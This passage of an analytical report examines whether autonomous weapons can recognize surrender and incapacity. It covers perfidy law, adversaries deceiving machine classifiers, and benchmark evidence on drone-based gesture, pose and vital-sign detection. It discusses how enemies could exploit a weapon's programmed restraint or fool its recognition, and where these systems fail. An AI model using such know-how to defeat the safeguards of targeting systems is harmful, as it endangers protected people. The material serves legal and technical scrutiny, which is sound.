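Ronald Arkin's argument that machines have no need to protect themselves suggests a way to avoid much of this danger. False surrenders are dangerous because someone has to approach the person surrendering. Barry was killed doing this at Goose Green, and the Saudi patrol at Khafji came under fire as it advanced. A human captor who waits to be certain may be killed first. A robot sent forward instead can hold fire until the person actually attacks, and if the trick succeeds, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

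This also changes the incentives, because a soldier who feigns surrender to a robot gives up the protection of a sincere surrender and can at best destroy a robot. The robot can also keep recording so that a person can later decide whether the surrender was false. For a robot alone in an empty street, Arkin's reply seems close to decisive, because there is little reason to guess at a soldier's sincerity when a wrong guess can kill a prisoner and waiting risks only the robot. An army with thousands of cheap robots could accept such losses more easily than one with a few expensive ones.

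The argument weakens when the machine is protecting someone. Suppose an armed robot escorts a convoy of ambulances, and a man with his hands up walks toward the vehicles. He may be surrendering, or he may be carrying a bomb. The robot's own survival doesn't matter, but that of the people behind it does, and each metre he covers reduces the time left to respond. The robot faces much the same choice as a human guard. It might do better by moving between the man and the vehicles or by telling him to stop, but if he keeps walking, perhaps because he is deaf or does not understand the language, waiting puts the people in the convoy at risk.

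Waiting also does little about soldiers who feign surrender to survive and fight elsewhere, because they want the machine to wait and then leave. A loitering munition has limited fuel or battery power, and its owner may need it for another task. If it leaves, the soldiers can pick up their rifles and kill people an hour later. An army could reduce this risk by sending troops to collect the soldiers or another machine to watch them, but both take resources away from the fighting.

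### Whether anyone can betray a machine's confidence

Article 37 prohibits inviting "the confidence of an adversary" in order to betray it. A soldier who raises both hands to an autonomous weapon, waits for it to hold fire and then kills someone nearby has exploited the law much as in any other feigned surrender. But if no human saw the gesture, it is unclear whether anyone's confidence was betrayed.

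The question of whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy first came up over computer networks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial statement of the law on cyber operations, considers malware that an enemy disguises as a manufacturer's update and sends to officials' pacemakers. The devices accept it automatically, then fail. Most of the manual's experts thought this would be perfidy, but a minority disagreed because they thought the confidence betrayed must be a human being's.

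Price sides with the minority, mainly because of the rule's wording. Price argues that an "adversary" is someone who can be killed, injured or captured, which a computer cannot be, and that the phrase "to lead him to believe" presupposes a mind. The definitions of the crime used by American military commissions and the International Criminal Court both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also argues that the rule exists to preserve trust between people. An army may lawfully use the enemy's passwords because armies are expected to guard their own, and Price would expect them to guard their computers too.

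Price acknowledges that this can look arbitrary. If the pacemaker's owner has to tap a screen to accept the false update, the attack deceives a person and counts as perfidy. If the device accepts the update by itself, the attack deceives no one and is not perfidy, though the owner dies either way. Price replies that the deception is what makes perfidy wrong, and that killing an enemy combatant without deceiving anyone does not make communication between enemies less credible.

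That reply is less convincing for surrender than for malware, because raised hands, unlike pacemaker updates, are a means of communication between armies. If soldiers regularly used the gesture to trick machines, human soldiers who heard about it or watched the footage would have good reason to doubt the next pair of raised hands, even if only software had been directly fooled.

Two other legal scholars at first took positions close to Price's. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, considered countermeasures that make a weapon's software classify soldiers as protected people. Kwik preferred to say that machines "cannot be fooled into anything" because they only execute their programming, rather than treat the weapon as an extension of its user's will, so that fooling the weapon fools the user. But Kwik thought the case for perfidy was stronger where a human operator cancels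 a strike because of the countermeasure. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, discussed a scenario by the legal scholar William Boothby in which an enemy abuses a weapon's programmed restraint toward white flags to attack people. Velenczei concluded that perfidy requires a kind of subjective reliance that AI systems lack.

Kwik and Velenczei have since argued the other side. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), they join Samuel White in proposing that reliance should be understood by its function, so that a system relies on a signal if it classifies something as protected and therefore withholds an attack it would otherwise have made. The article mostly concerns machines that deceive other machines, such as a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical signals and then releases armed drones, but it also treats a human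 pilot who broadcasts protected signals to an air defence system as perfidious. To count as perfidy, the deception must be deliberate and must result in harm to people.

Their main reason is what they call a compliance paradox. The more reliably a weapon spares people who show protected signs, the more an enemy gains by faking those signs. A machine's lack of fear or pity doesn't protect against this, because the enemy is exploiting its consistency. If the law allowed the trick, armies would have a reason to make their weapons less responsive to surrender. Shared software would make the problem worse, because a deception that worked on one weapon could work on every weapon running the same software.

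Price had anticipated this objection and agreed that armies might loosen the rules in their weapons' software. Price proposed extending the separate ban on misusing recognized emblems, such as the red cross, to images that only a machine would read as an emblem. That might work for medical vehicles, but it would do little for surrender, because the usual signs are raised hands, a dropped rifle or a body lying still, which nobody could register or reserve as emblems.

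The functional reading fits the purpose of the rule better, while Price's reading is closer to its wording. The wording is likely to matter most in a criminal trial, where a prosecutor would have to show that the accused deceived one or more persons. In practice, the gap between the readings may be fairly narrow because, according to the *Tallinn Manual* as Price reports it, the person deceived need not be the person killed. If a weapon reports a surrender and a commander sends troops forward to collect the prisoners, an ambush would betray the commander's confidence, even though a machine detected the raised hands first. It is uncertain whether the enemy breaks the rule when a weapon holds fire without alerting anyone and the delay gives the enemy time to kill.

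Whichever reading prevails, Article 41 still binds the weapon's user. Kwik notes that an enemy who breaks the rules does not release the other side from its duties in attack. If false surrenders had defeated its weapons' recognition, an army could improve the sensors, lengthen the observation time or withdraw the weapons, but it could not lawfully program them to ignore raised hands.

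## Tests of whether machines can recognize postures and gestures of surrender

A weapon that spares anyone with raised hands, whether or not they are sincere, must still detect the gesture. Researchers have tested many parts of this ability, mostly with civilian drones and volunteers, and some parts work well. But no public test seems to measure how well machines recognize surrender in realistic combat, so most of the evidence is indirect.

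### From a camera image to a classification

A conventional recognition system works in stages:

1. A detector finds each human figure in the image and draws a box around it.
2. A pose estimator locates joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, which together form a stick figure.
3. A tracker links the figures from one image to the next, so that the system can connect a soldier whose hands are up now with the one who held a rifle two seconds ago.
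4. A second detector looks for objects such as a rifle or a white cloth.
5. A classifier takes the sequence of images or stick figures and picks the best match from a list of actions.

Errors accumulate across the stages of recognizing a surrender. Suppose that soldiers surrender in view of a drone, that the system recognizes a surrender only if every stage works, and that failures at different stages are independent. With invented success rates that each look respectable on their own, the system recognizes only 62% of the surrenders.

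| Stage | Success rate | Soldiers still correctly processed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the person | 95% | 950 |
| Locate the joints | 90% | 855 |
| Follow the person | 95% | 812 |
| Detect objects | 85% | 690 |
| Classify the action | 90% | 621 |

In practice the failures would overlap, because smoke that hides a wrist probably hides a rifle too. Depending on how much they overlap, the same five rates could produce anywhere from 550 to 850 recognized surrenders. Multiplying laboratory scores therefore gives only a rough estimate of how the whole system would perform.

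Not all 379 failures in the example would lead to an attack on a surrendering soldier. The weapon would probably not attack the 50 soldiers it never detected. Whether it attacks the other 329 depends on its default. If it attacks every detected soldier unless it recognizes a surrender, it attacks all of them. If it attacks only people it detects aiming or firing, most of them survive even though it failed to recognize their surrender.

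Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, don't need separate stages. A user can ask whether the person in the picture is surrendering. But the model still has to detect the same details, and a mistake about the hands can make its answer wrong.

### People a few pixels tall

Distance limits every stage of recognition because a person farther away takes up fewer pixels. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a standing adult seen from the side at 100 metres is about 29 pixels tall, and a hand is one or two pixels wide. At 300 metres, the whole person is about 10 pixels tall. A zoom lens can restore the detail, but it shows only a small part of the scene, so the drone's software has to determine where to point the camera.

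Real aerial images have the same problem. Zhan and Yuan (2026) report in *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* that objects in drone footage can shrink to 10 pixels. They tested 11 vision-language models on low-altitude images and found that they could not handle object detection or estimate the drone's altitude. They attribute this partly to training on internet pictures, which look very different from aerial views.

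Soldiers may be harder to detect than civilians, for a similar reason. *Video-Based Performance Evaluation for ECR Drills in Synthetic Training Environments*, a 2025 study of soldiers in training, found that an existing person detector did worse on soldiers because public datasets contain few of them. The researchers improved the detector by training it further on their own footage. An army could do the same but would need pictures of the enemy's soldiers as well as its own, including soldiers who have taken off helmets and body armour to surrender.

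Locating joints from a drone is also difficult. *UAV-Human* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes 22,476 drone images with 17 joints marked on each person. The better of two pose estimators scored 56.9 out of 100, even though the drone hovered only two to eight metres up. The score combines missed people, false detections and badly placed joints, so it isn't the percentage of joints located correctly. Pose estimators have improved since 2021, but most weapons would have to locate joints from much farther away.

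The stick figure doesn't show whether the person is armed. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a system that combines the results of two neural networks, one that examines the body's posture and one that examines the area around the hands. Posture helps because people hold guns in characteristic ways. To recognize surrender, however, a system has to establish that the hands are empty. If a hand is only two pixels in the image, failing to detect a gun is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

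### Recognizing actions from drones

UAV-Human is also one of the main tests of action recognition from the air. Li and colleagues filmed 119 people performing 155 activities at 45 sites, by day and night, including in rain, wind and fog. The activities include smoking, digging, stabbing, escaping, calling for help and signalling to a drone. In the main test, 89 people appeared in the training videos and the other 30 in the test videos.

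A standard video model of the time named the right activity in 24% of the colour videos, compared with less than 1% expected from guessing. It did slightly better with infrared video (27%) and night-vision video (29%), which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the many scenes filmed in the dark. The infrared video came from a depth camera that records reflected infrared light, so this was not a test of thermal imaging, which detects body heat.

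Methods that worked from stick figures did better. The best scored 38% with one group of 30 test people and 67% with another. The method and the list of activities were the same, so the difference came from the choice of people. Any score for surrender recognition could depend just as heavily on who played the surrendering soldiers.

The camera angle matters about as much. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped these videos by how steeply the drone's camera pointed down. They trained recognizers on views within 30 degrees of horizontal, then tested them on similar views and on views steeper than 40 degrees. Each test had 3,100 videos of the same 155 activities. The standard recognizer that did best on the steep views scored 33.94% on them, down from 66.45% on the shallow views. Another, which had done slightly better on the shallow views, fell to 25.45%. Xia and colleagues'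 own method for correcting this problem reached only 35.55% on the steep views.

Some of the drop may have other causes, because nearly a third of the steep videos were new recordings, most made with a different drone. But on views between 30 and 40 degrees, the accuracy of the researchers' own method was between its other two scores, as one would expect if the angle were the main cause. Poor accuracy at steep angles is a serious problem for a loitering munition that dives at its target. From directly above, arms raised straight up almost merge with the outline of the head and shoulders. Training on steep views would probably help, but it could not recover limbs hidden from the camera.

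These averages may understate how well a machine could recognize the standard gesture. Many of the 155 activities differ only in small movements, whereas raising both arms changes the outline of the whole body. *UAV-GESTURE* (2019) reported 91.9% accuracy on 13 signals used for directing aircraft and helicopters, which also rely on large arm movements. Its dataset contained only 119 videos of 10 people, filmed outdoors by a hovering drone. A modern system could probably detect two raised arms reliably at close range, in good light and from a shallow angle, but there is much less evidence that it could do so in other conditions.

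High accuracy scores can be misleading when a system is tested on the same people it was trained on. In *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2021), Liu and Szirányi reported more than 99% accuracy on ten gestures that people might use to communicate with a rescue drone. In *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (2026), Varga pointed out that Liu and Szirányi had filmed only six people and randomly set aside 10% of the images for testing. The same people therefore appeared in both the training and test sets, and the test images could be nearly identical to training images. Such a test measures whether the system can recognize the gestures of six familiar people, but a weapon would have to recognize gestures from people who were almost all new to it.

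### Vision-language models on aerial images

*Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose vision-language models on about 18,000 multiple-choice questions about drone images. Over 90% of the regions relevant to the questions took up less than 1% of the image. Four human evaluators, who could zoom in, answered many of the same kinds of question.

In one task, the models had to say which way a pedestrian was facing. They scored between about 21% and 40%, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. People averaged 96% on the group of five spatial tasks that included this one. A weapon might need to know which way a soldier is facing to tell whether the soldier is walking toward its own troops or away from them, or where a rifle is pointing.

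The models did much better at inferring an activity or situation from several details, which is closer to what recognizing a surrender requires. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 78.66%, compared with 97.39% for people and 20% for guessing. These questions were about ordinary scenes, not combat. The study also left out the strongest models available by late 2026, so current models may do better. The human score is not a standard for soldiers, because the evaluators were looking at still pictures and were not under fire.

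Wu and colleagues trained two small models on their dataset of aerial images. Accuracy at identifying which way a pedestrian was facing rose from 29% to 71% in one model and to 65% in the other, but accuracy at inferring situations rose by only two or three percentage points. More data might therefore solve much of the problem of seeing small figures but help less with working out what they are doing.

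The dataset also includes pairs of colour and thermal images of the same scene. Gemini answered 86% of the reasoning questions about these pairs correctly. Adding the thermal image to the colour image raised the accuracy of one model trained on the dataset by about 10 points, but the same model without that training did not benefit consistently. Thermal cameras can find a warm body in darkness, which helps with the first stage of recognition, but they record heat rather than colour, so a white flag may look like any other piece of cloth.

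Identifying a gesture is also easier than deciding how to respond to it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined 600 close-up photographs of six hand gestures with eight settings, such as a hospital ward or a road with moving traffic. An open palm might be a greeting in one setting and an emergency stop signal in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right safety response only 53.3% of the time. A rule that ignored the pictures and gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%.

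When Kim and colleagues told the models in words which gesture the person was making, the models' scores rose by at most 3.2 points, so failure to identify the gesture in the image was not the main problem. This fits the earlier distinction between recognizing a standard sign and judging what an unusual one means. The result is limited because GPT-4o is now an old model and the researchers' correct answers rest on only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, some of them debatable.

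How the models handled ambiguous evidence is more worrying for a weapon. In a quarter of the cases, the right answer was that the evidence was ambiguous and someone should check. GPT-4o gave that answer about as often as it should have, though not always in the right cases. Of the four other models, one gave it 16 times in 4,800 and three never did. A weapon built on one of these four would seldom refer a decision to a human, even if its designers had made that possible.

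Models can also have difficulty with rare gestures. *Zero-MELO* (2026), a study of very subtle movements such as pressing the lips together, found that models gave many video clips the same few labels. Associations learned from language often outweighed what was in the image. A general-purpose model might likewise give a surrender a more familiar label. However, the study did not test raised arms, which are much easier to see than pressed lips.

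### What changes in flight

Most of these tests use recorded images. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) instead describes a flying drone that obeys gestures from an authorized person. Six kinds of behaviour appeared only in flight, and several would matter for recognizing surrender.

In one test, the system briefly lost track of a face but kept analysing the place where it had been. After the researchers made the system discard detections older than about a third of a second, the share of images in which it was apparently examining the background fell from 56% to 20%. Both components had been working correctly, but the way they shared information caused the fault, so testing each one separately would not have revealed it.

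The drone also switched often between classifying the person as authorized and unauthorized. The researchers cut the switches from 78.5 to 15.7 a minute by requiring stronger evidence for each one, but the system then accepted an impostor in 5.6% of the images that showed one, up from none. A weapon would face a similar trade-off. One that changes its classification slowly may go on treating a soldier as a fighter for a moment after the soldier's hands go up, while one that changes quickly may restart an attack because of a single blurred image.

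Commands that relied on movement nearly always failed. To signal "forward" or "back", a person moved an arm one way and then returned it, which looked like the opposite command. Holding a fixed pose worked much better, though "back" still scored only 0.336, against 0.777 for "forward". Putting down a rifle is ambiguous in the same way, since a soldier who bends toward the ground and straightens up may have either dropped a weapon or picked one up. To distinguish the two, the system would have to detect where the rifle was before and after the movement.

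A small drone's onboard computer also limits which models the drone can use. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language model with a billion parameters on board a commercial drone. The model updated its planned path ten times a second, which is quick enough to respond to a person's movements, but it was tiny by current standards and completed only 48% of its navigation tasks in unfamiliar real places. In Drone-PUR, the smallest model of one family was 60% accurate at inferring situations and the largest was 71% accurate, so a model small enough to run on board may be less accurate. Sending the video to a larger computer would avoid this limit, but only while the radio link worked.

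### Conditions that the tests leave out

The published tests cover some poor viewing conditions. UAV-Human includes footage of people in darkness, in fog and partly hidden by umbrellas, and Drone-PUR keeps some targets that are partly out of view. Neither reproduces a battlefield, where smoke, dust, rubble and damaged sensors may all affect the same few seconds of video.

An experiment in Drone-PUR suggests that smoke might mislead a model by hiding small but important details. Wu and colleagues took questions that depended on at least four small regions of an image and covered those regions with grey patches. Accuracy fell with each added patch. With four regions covered, Gemini did worse on the questions about colour and thermal images than models did with no picture at all, apparently because the rest of the scene misled it. The rest of the picture might similarly make a soldier in a trench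 look more like a fighter when his empty hands are out of sight.

People in the tests are usually acting on request. Soldiers who are really surrendering may shake, stumble, raise one arm, lower it to climb over a wall, or freeze. Results for pedestrians' traffic gestures give some idea of how hard natural signals can be to recognize. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which vision-language models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 at classifying these gestures, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false detections. Experts scored only 0.70, so some of the gestures were probably ambiguous to anyone.

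A classifier with a fixed list of actions can't identify a signal that isn't on the list. It will choose the closest listed action or, if its designers have allowed for this, flag the result as uncertain. For example, it might apply the label "crouching" to a soldier who kneels with bowed head after pushing a rifle out of a trench. Vision-language models can describe actions outside any list, but none of these studies measures whether they would describe this soldier's actions correctly.

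Tests on recorded video also give the machine more time than a weapon would have. UAV-OVO sampled each video five times along its length, used three crops of each sample and averaged the results. The videos had already been cut to contain the action. A weapon has to notice when a surrender begins and can't wait for the rest of the footage. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second can make out a soldier's hands only within 100 metres, it has four seconds before impact to recognize the gesture, check that it is not a passing movement and turn away.

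### The missing test of surrender

Five searches in late 2026 found no public dataset of surrenders and no published score for how well machines recognize them. Three of the searches covered an archive of research preprints and two covered the wider web, using terms such as "surrender gestures", "raised hands", "hors de combat" and "battlefield footage". So few searches could easily have missed something, and armies or manufacturers may have secret results.

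The closest work found is a proposal by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests adapting pose estimation to recognize surrendering and wounded people from drones. Developers would collect colour and infrared footage from the internet and military archives, label it, and train a model small enough to run on a weapon. The model would at least sort people into protected and unprotected, then either prompt an operator to abort the attack or abort it automatically. Hinck and colleagues did not train such a model, so there are no accuracy results.

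The plan by Hinck and colleagues also shows why good data would be hard to get. Warring sides often post drone videos online to publicize an attack, so these videos are unlikely to be a fair sample of surrenders. The plan also calls for data on soldiers lying in ambush, who can resemble the wounded. Someone would have to tell the two apart, often without knowing what happened before or after the clip.

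Some researchers are fairly optimistic. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists basic signs of surrender, and potentially people hors de combat, among the things software could learn to identify. It describes these problems as ranging from "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its worked example is detecting Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. Those markings have a standard design and stay in place, so they are much easier to recognize than a frightened person's attempt to surrender.

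### Claims for SGR-A1, URSA and Athena AI

The best-known claim that a working weapon can recognize surrender concerns the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. According to descriptions of the gun, it recognizes raised arms as surrender. This is plausible for a fixed camera watching a cleared strip of land, where an intruder stands upright and little else could confuse the software, but it is a product claim rather than a measured result. Even a good result at the border would be weak evidence that a drone could recognize surrender from above a ruined street. Accounts also differ on whether the gun can fire without an operator's approval.

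DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the URSA programme (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy) to help troops tell hostile people from harmless ones in cities. In a scenario the agency used to explain the idea, a drone with a loudspeaker warns someone approaching a military base. Other drones watch whether the person turns back, and the system reports its observations to a human supervisor. A person's reaction can provide evidence that a single image cannot, although someone who ignores a warning may not have understood it. The scenario describes what DARPA hoped to build, so it isn't evidence that anyone succeeded.

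Athena AI, an Australian company, makes software that identifies people and objects in military imagery and alerts human operators to those that may be protected, such as hospitals. The software is a decision aid, so a person can still correct its mistakes. A list of what such software can identify does not show how reliably it identifies them. To judge a claim that it recognizes surrender, a buyer would need to know how many surrendering people the developers tested it on, at what distances and in what conditions, and how often it missed a surrender or reported one that had not happened.

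## Tests of whether machines can detect injury and unconsciousness from a distance

An unconscious soldier cannot raise their hands, so a weapon that recognized every gesture of surrender could still attack incapacitated people. To avoid this, it would have to infer their condition from their bodies. Rescue researchers have built machines that do part of this task and have tested them more thoroughly than anyone seems to have tested the recognition of surrender. However, these machines are designed to find people who need help, most of whom want to be found.

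### What sensors can pick up from a body

Breathing is the easiest vital sign to detect remotely. Each resting breath moves the chest by roughly half a centimetre, which a camera can record as a shift in the image. With the 1,920-pixel camera from the earlier example, each pixel covers about 5 millimetres at a distance of 8 metres, so a breath shifts the chest by about one pixel in the image. At 100 metres, each pixel covers 6 centimetres, and the shift is less than a tenth of a pixel. Zooming in helps but also magnifies the drone's vibration. Body armour or a thick coat can hide the movement at any distance.

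A camera can also detect a pulse, because each heartbeat slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. This requires bare skin, steady light and several seconds without much movement. The signal is weaker in darker skin, and mud or camouflage paint can block it.

Thermal cameras work in the dark, and at close range some can detect warm air leaving the nostrils. Hinck and colleagues estimate that thermal cameras have a range of kilometres but list limited resolution as a drawback. A camera may therefore show a warm shape from much farther away than it can show any detail of the person's condition. A dead body takes hours to cool, so warmth does not prove that someone is alive. Heavy clothing traps body heat, and a foil blanket can hide most of it from the camera.

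Radar measures chest movement from phase shifts in the returning radio wave. If the chest moves a distance *d* toward the radar, the phase shifts by 4π*d*/λ, where λ is the wavelength. For a 24-gigahertz radar, whose wavelength is 12.5 millimetres, a breath that moves the chest 5 millimetres shifts the phase by about 290 degrees, and a heartbeat that moves it 0.3 millimetres shifts the phase by about 17 degrees. These waves pass through ordinary clothing, and radars that use longer wavelengths can detect people under rubble. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, rescuers used FINDER, a ground-based radar developed by NASA, to find four men buried under debris.

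The same formula explains why radar is harder to use from the air. A drone that drifts 0.3 millimetres shifts the phase as much as the heartbeat does, and a hovering drone drifts much farther. Software can correct for some of this drift by comparing the chest with the ground beside it. A parked robot has less drift to correct, but the person's movements can still hide the heartbeat signal.

A colour camera may detect a pool of blood on pale concrete but miss the same amount soaked into a dark, wet uniform. A thermal camera can detect fresh blood because it is warm, but the blood soon cools. Neither camera can detect internal bleeding. To test consciousness, a machine can speak through a loudspeaker and look or listen for a response, but a drone's rotors may drown out a weak voice. Some conscious people will also not respond, as with shouted orders.

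### Signs of life from a hovering drone

In *Life Signs Detector Using a Drone in Disaster Zones* (2019), Al-Naji and colleagues at the University of South Australia tested whether a drone's camera could distinguish living people from a lifeless body. They filmed eight volunteers and a mannequin lying on the ground in various poses. The drone hovered four to eight metres away, in daylight and light wind, and filmed for about a minute at a time. The software analysed the video for regular chest movement and correctly separated the eight people from the mannequin. Because it relied on movement, remaining body heat should not have caused it to classify a dead person as living.

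The experiment showed that the method can work, but it was too small to establish how often it fails. Software that fails on 31% of people would still have about a 5% chance of getting eight out of eight right. Because it used only one mannequin, the experiment provides even less evidence about how often the software would detect breathing in a lifeless body. The volunteers were also healthy and awake. Distinguishing the living from the dead helps rescuers decide where to go first, but it doesn't distinguish an unconscious soldier from one waiting in ambush, because both are breathing.

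### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA has run the largest public test of remote injury assessment. In its Triage Challenge, which began in 2023, teams send drones and ground robots into mock disasters where actors and manikins display simulated injuries. The scenes can include smoke, darkness and rubble. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) sometimes allow people to steer the machines, but software must find and assess the casualties without human help, and the machines may not touch anyone.

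For the final in November 2026, DARPA tested the main skills on four separate courses, which it called gates:

| Gate | Task | Minimum needed for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Find casualties within 15 minutes | 60% found |
| Rapid triage | Sort casualties at known positions into five categories within 5 minutes | 60% sorted correctly |
| Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
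| Vital signs | Measure heart rate to within 5 beats a minute and breathing to within 3 breaths a minute | Both rates correct for three casualties |

The five triage categories are life-threatening bleeding, life-threatening breathing problems, less urgent and able to walk, less urgent and unable to walk, and dead. Low minimums suggest that DARPA did not expect near-perfect results, though they don't show how well the best teams did. On the trauma course, reporting a wound on the wrong side of the body still counts as correct.

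The first two gates reward speed and penalize false reports. At the first gate, the scoring system counts the casualties found so far every five seconds and subtracts half the number of false reports. The final score is the sum of these counts as a percentage of what a team would earn by finding everyone immediately. Suppose that five minutes into the run, a team correctly reports ten of 20 casualties and makes four false reports, then finds nobody else. It earns eight of 20 possible points at each count for the remaining two-thirds of the run, so it scores 27 out of 100.

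A false report loses half as many points as a correct one earns, so reporting a possible casualty raises a team's expected score whenever the casualty is more than one-third likely to be real. DARPA limits the number of reports to discourage guessing. This low threshold makes sense for rescuers, who would rather walk to an empty spot than leave someone to bleed, but an army deciding when to hold fire might demand much stronger evidence. The contest scores do not show how many incapacitated people the same software would miss at a stricter threshold.

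Results have varied greatly from one scene to another. The 2025 scenarios were a daytime air crash and a night attack on a convoy. According to DARPA, the team DART won with 728 points, ahead of RoboScout with 630 and Coordinated Robotics with 546. But DART scored 536 of its points in one run and only 192 in the other, where three teams beat it. Scores are the total for correctly identified injury components minus penalties for wrong reports, so they cannot be converted into error rates. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, the university's team won an award for finding the most casualties, yet it came second overall, so finding people and assessing them are evidently separate skills.

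RoboScout won the 2026 final and its $1.5 million grand prize. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a simulated tornado at an open-air market with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in cellars or slumped in cars, and others wandered about asking for help. The team used drones it had built itself and three four-legged Spot robots. The prize shows that RoboScout beat its rivals, but it doesn't show how many of the 54 casualties RoboScout assessed correctly. The championship score also depended partly on human medics, who joined the machines ten minutes into the run. Severely injured casualties whom the medics reached in time accounted for 20% of the basic score.

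RoboScout member Gaus, quoted in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, said that humans are good at recognizing unusual cases, but robots miss anything that wasn't in their training data. The same weakness affects how well they recognize unfamiliar surrender signals. Wounds may vary even more than gestures, because injured people do not choose how they look.

### Finding people on the ground in search and rescue

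Searchers usually need to know whether anyone is there, which is easier to determine than whether a person is injured. In *Search and rescue with airborne optical sectioning* (2020), Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber looked for people under dense forest, where branches hide most of a body from any one position. Their drone took thermal images from many positions, and software combined them so that the ground stayed sharp while the trees blurred. The system found 93% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct. The method suits people who stay in one place, including both the injured and soldiers lying in ambush, because anyone who moves between images blurs along with the trees.

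NOMAD, a 2023 dataset from the University of Notre Dame, contains nearly 43,000 labelled images of 100 actors walking, lying down and hiding, filmed from 10 to 90 metres away. The labels mark each person and record how much of the body is visible, but not anyone's medical condition. A detector could therefore score perfectly on NOMAD without being able to tell an injured person from one taking cover.

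### Why rescue results transfer poorly to weapons

Rescue machines can get close to the people they assess. DARPA lets ground robots approach within two metres of a casualty, and its limit for drones rises with weight, from one metre for those under 175 grams to ten metres for those over five kilograms. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a system that divides the work accordingly. Its drones find casualties and film them from above, while its ground robots measure vital signs and locate injuries. An attacking drone would often have to do all of this alone and from much farther away.

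Rescue machines also have more time. In the vital-signs test, they can ask an actor to keep still for up to 30 seconds, and the organizers compare each breathing estimate with the actor's rate over the previous minute. A loitering munition flying at 25 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in one minute. A small hovering drone could watch for longer, but nearby soldiers might hear it and shoot it down.

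Another problem with using actors is that, under the scoring system, the correct answer for a healthy person pretending to be unconscious is "unresponsive". DARPA classifies someone as unresponsive if they lie without moving their limbs and make no sound after two spoken prompts. A fighter playing dead could easily meet that definition. If the machine also detected a pulse, the fighter would get the highest priority for evacuation.

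Triage also uses different criteria from Article 41. Medics need to know how badly someone is hurt and how soon they need treatment, whereas a lawful attacker needs to know whether that person can still defend themselves. A soldier bleeding dangerously from the leg needs urgent treatment but may still be firing a rifle. A soldier with a broken ankle needs treatment less urgently and can't walk, but may also be firing. Someone dazed and blinded by an explosion may be able to walk when told to but unable to fight. DARPA's triage definitions don't mention weapons, because medics don't need that information to set priorities. Even if a system's triage score were perfect, someone would therefore still have to apply the legal threshold for incapacity, which lawyers dispute.

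### Three soldiers lying still

Suppose three enemy soldiers in the same uniform are lying beside a road at dusk, each with a rifle within reach. An explosion has knocked the first unconscious. The second is unhurt and sheltering from shellfire. The third is waiting to ambush a patrol. None has surrendered, so only the unconscious soldier is hors de combat.

| Evidence | Unconscious | Sheltering | Waiting in ambush |
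|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Limp posture; perhaps no visible wound | Flat or curled up, perhaps covering the head | Flat, perhaps facing the road, or imitating a limp body |
| Thermal camera | Warm body | Warm body | Warm body, unless covered |
| Radar or close video of the chest | Breathing, perhaps irregular | Breathing, perhaps fast | Breathing, perhaps fast or deliberately slow |
| Spoken prompt | No response | May respond, or stay silent out of fear | Probably no response |
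| Footage of the past ten minutes | An explosion, then a fall | A run for cover as shells land | A careful move into position |

Thermal imaging can show that three people are there, and radar can show that all three are alive, but neither can show who is able to fight. Measuring heart rate would not help much, because blood loss and fear can both raise it. The colour camera could show that someone is incapacitated in an extreme case, such as a severed leg in a large pool of blood. If no wounds were visible, it would have to rely on posture, which the third soldier can fake.

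A spoken prompt can give useful evidence, mostly when a soldier responds. A soldier who answers or lifts a hand is conscious, although they may still be too badly hurt to fight. Any of the three soldiers could stay silent. The prompt would also reveal to the third soldier that the machine had found them, which might lead them to surrender or to open fire. That risk could be acceptable if the robot were cheap and no friendly troops were nearby.

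The most useful evidence is probably footage of how each soldier came to be lying there. A drone that had watched the road for ten minutes might have recorded the explosion and the fall, while footage from one that had just arrived would show only three motionless bodies. Even good footage can become outdated, because the first soldier may wake up after a minute, and a shell may wound the second without visibly changing their position.

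## Drones, robots and surrender in Ukraine

Drones film much of the front in Ukraine almost continuously, so cameras have probably recorded more attempts to surrender there than in any earlier war. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones since at least November 2022 and to armed ground robots since at least 2025. In the cases with detailed accounts, the machines were remotely piloted, so people chose the targets and recognized the surrenders. These cases are good evidence of how soldiers try to signal to a machine and how people interpret the signals through its camera. There is much less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

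### The "I Want to Live" procedure

Ukraine launched the "I Want to Live" project in September 2022 to help Russian soldiers surrender. That December, its General Staff published a Russian-language video on surrendering to a quadcopter, a small drone that can hover. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, lists most of the steps, and Schneier (2022), in *How to Surrender to a Drone*, quotes further details:

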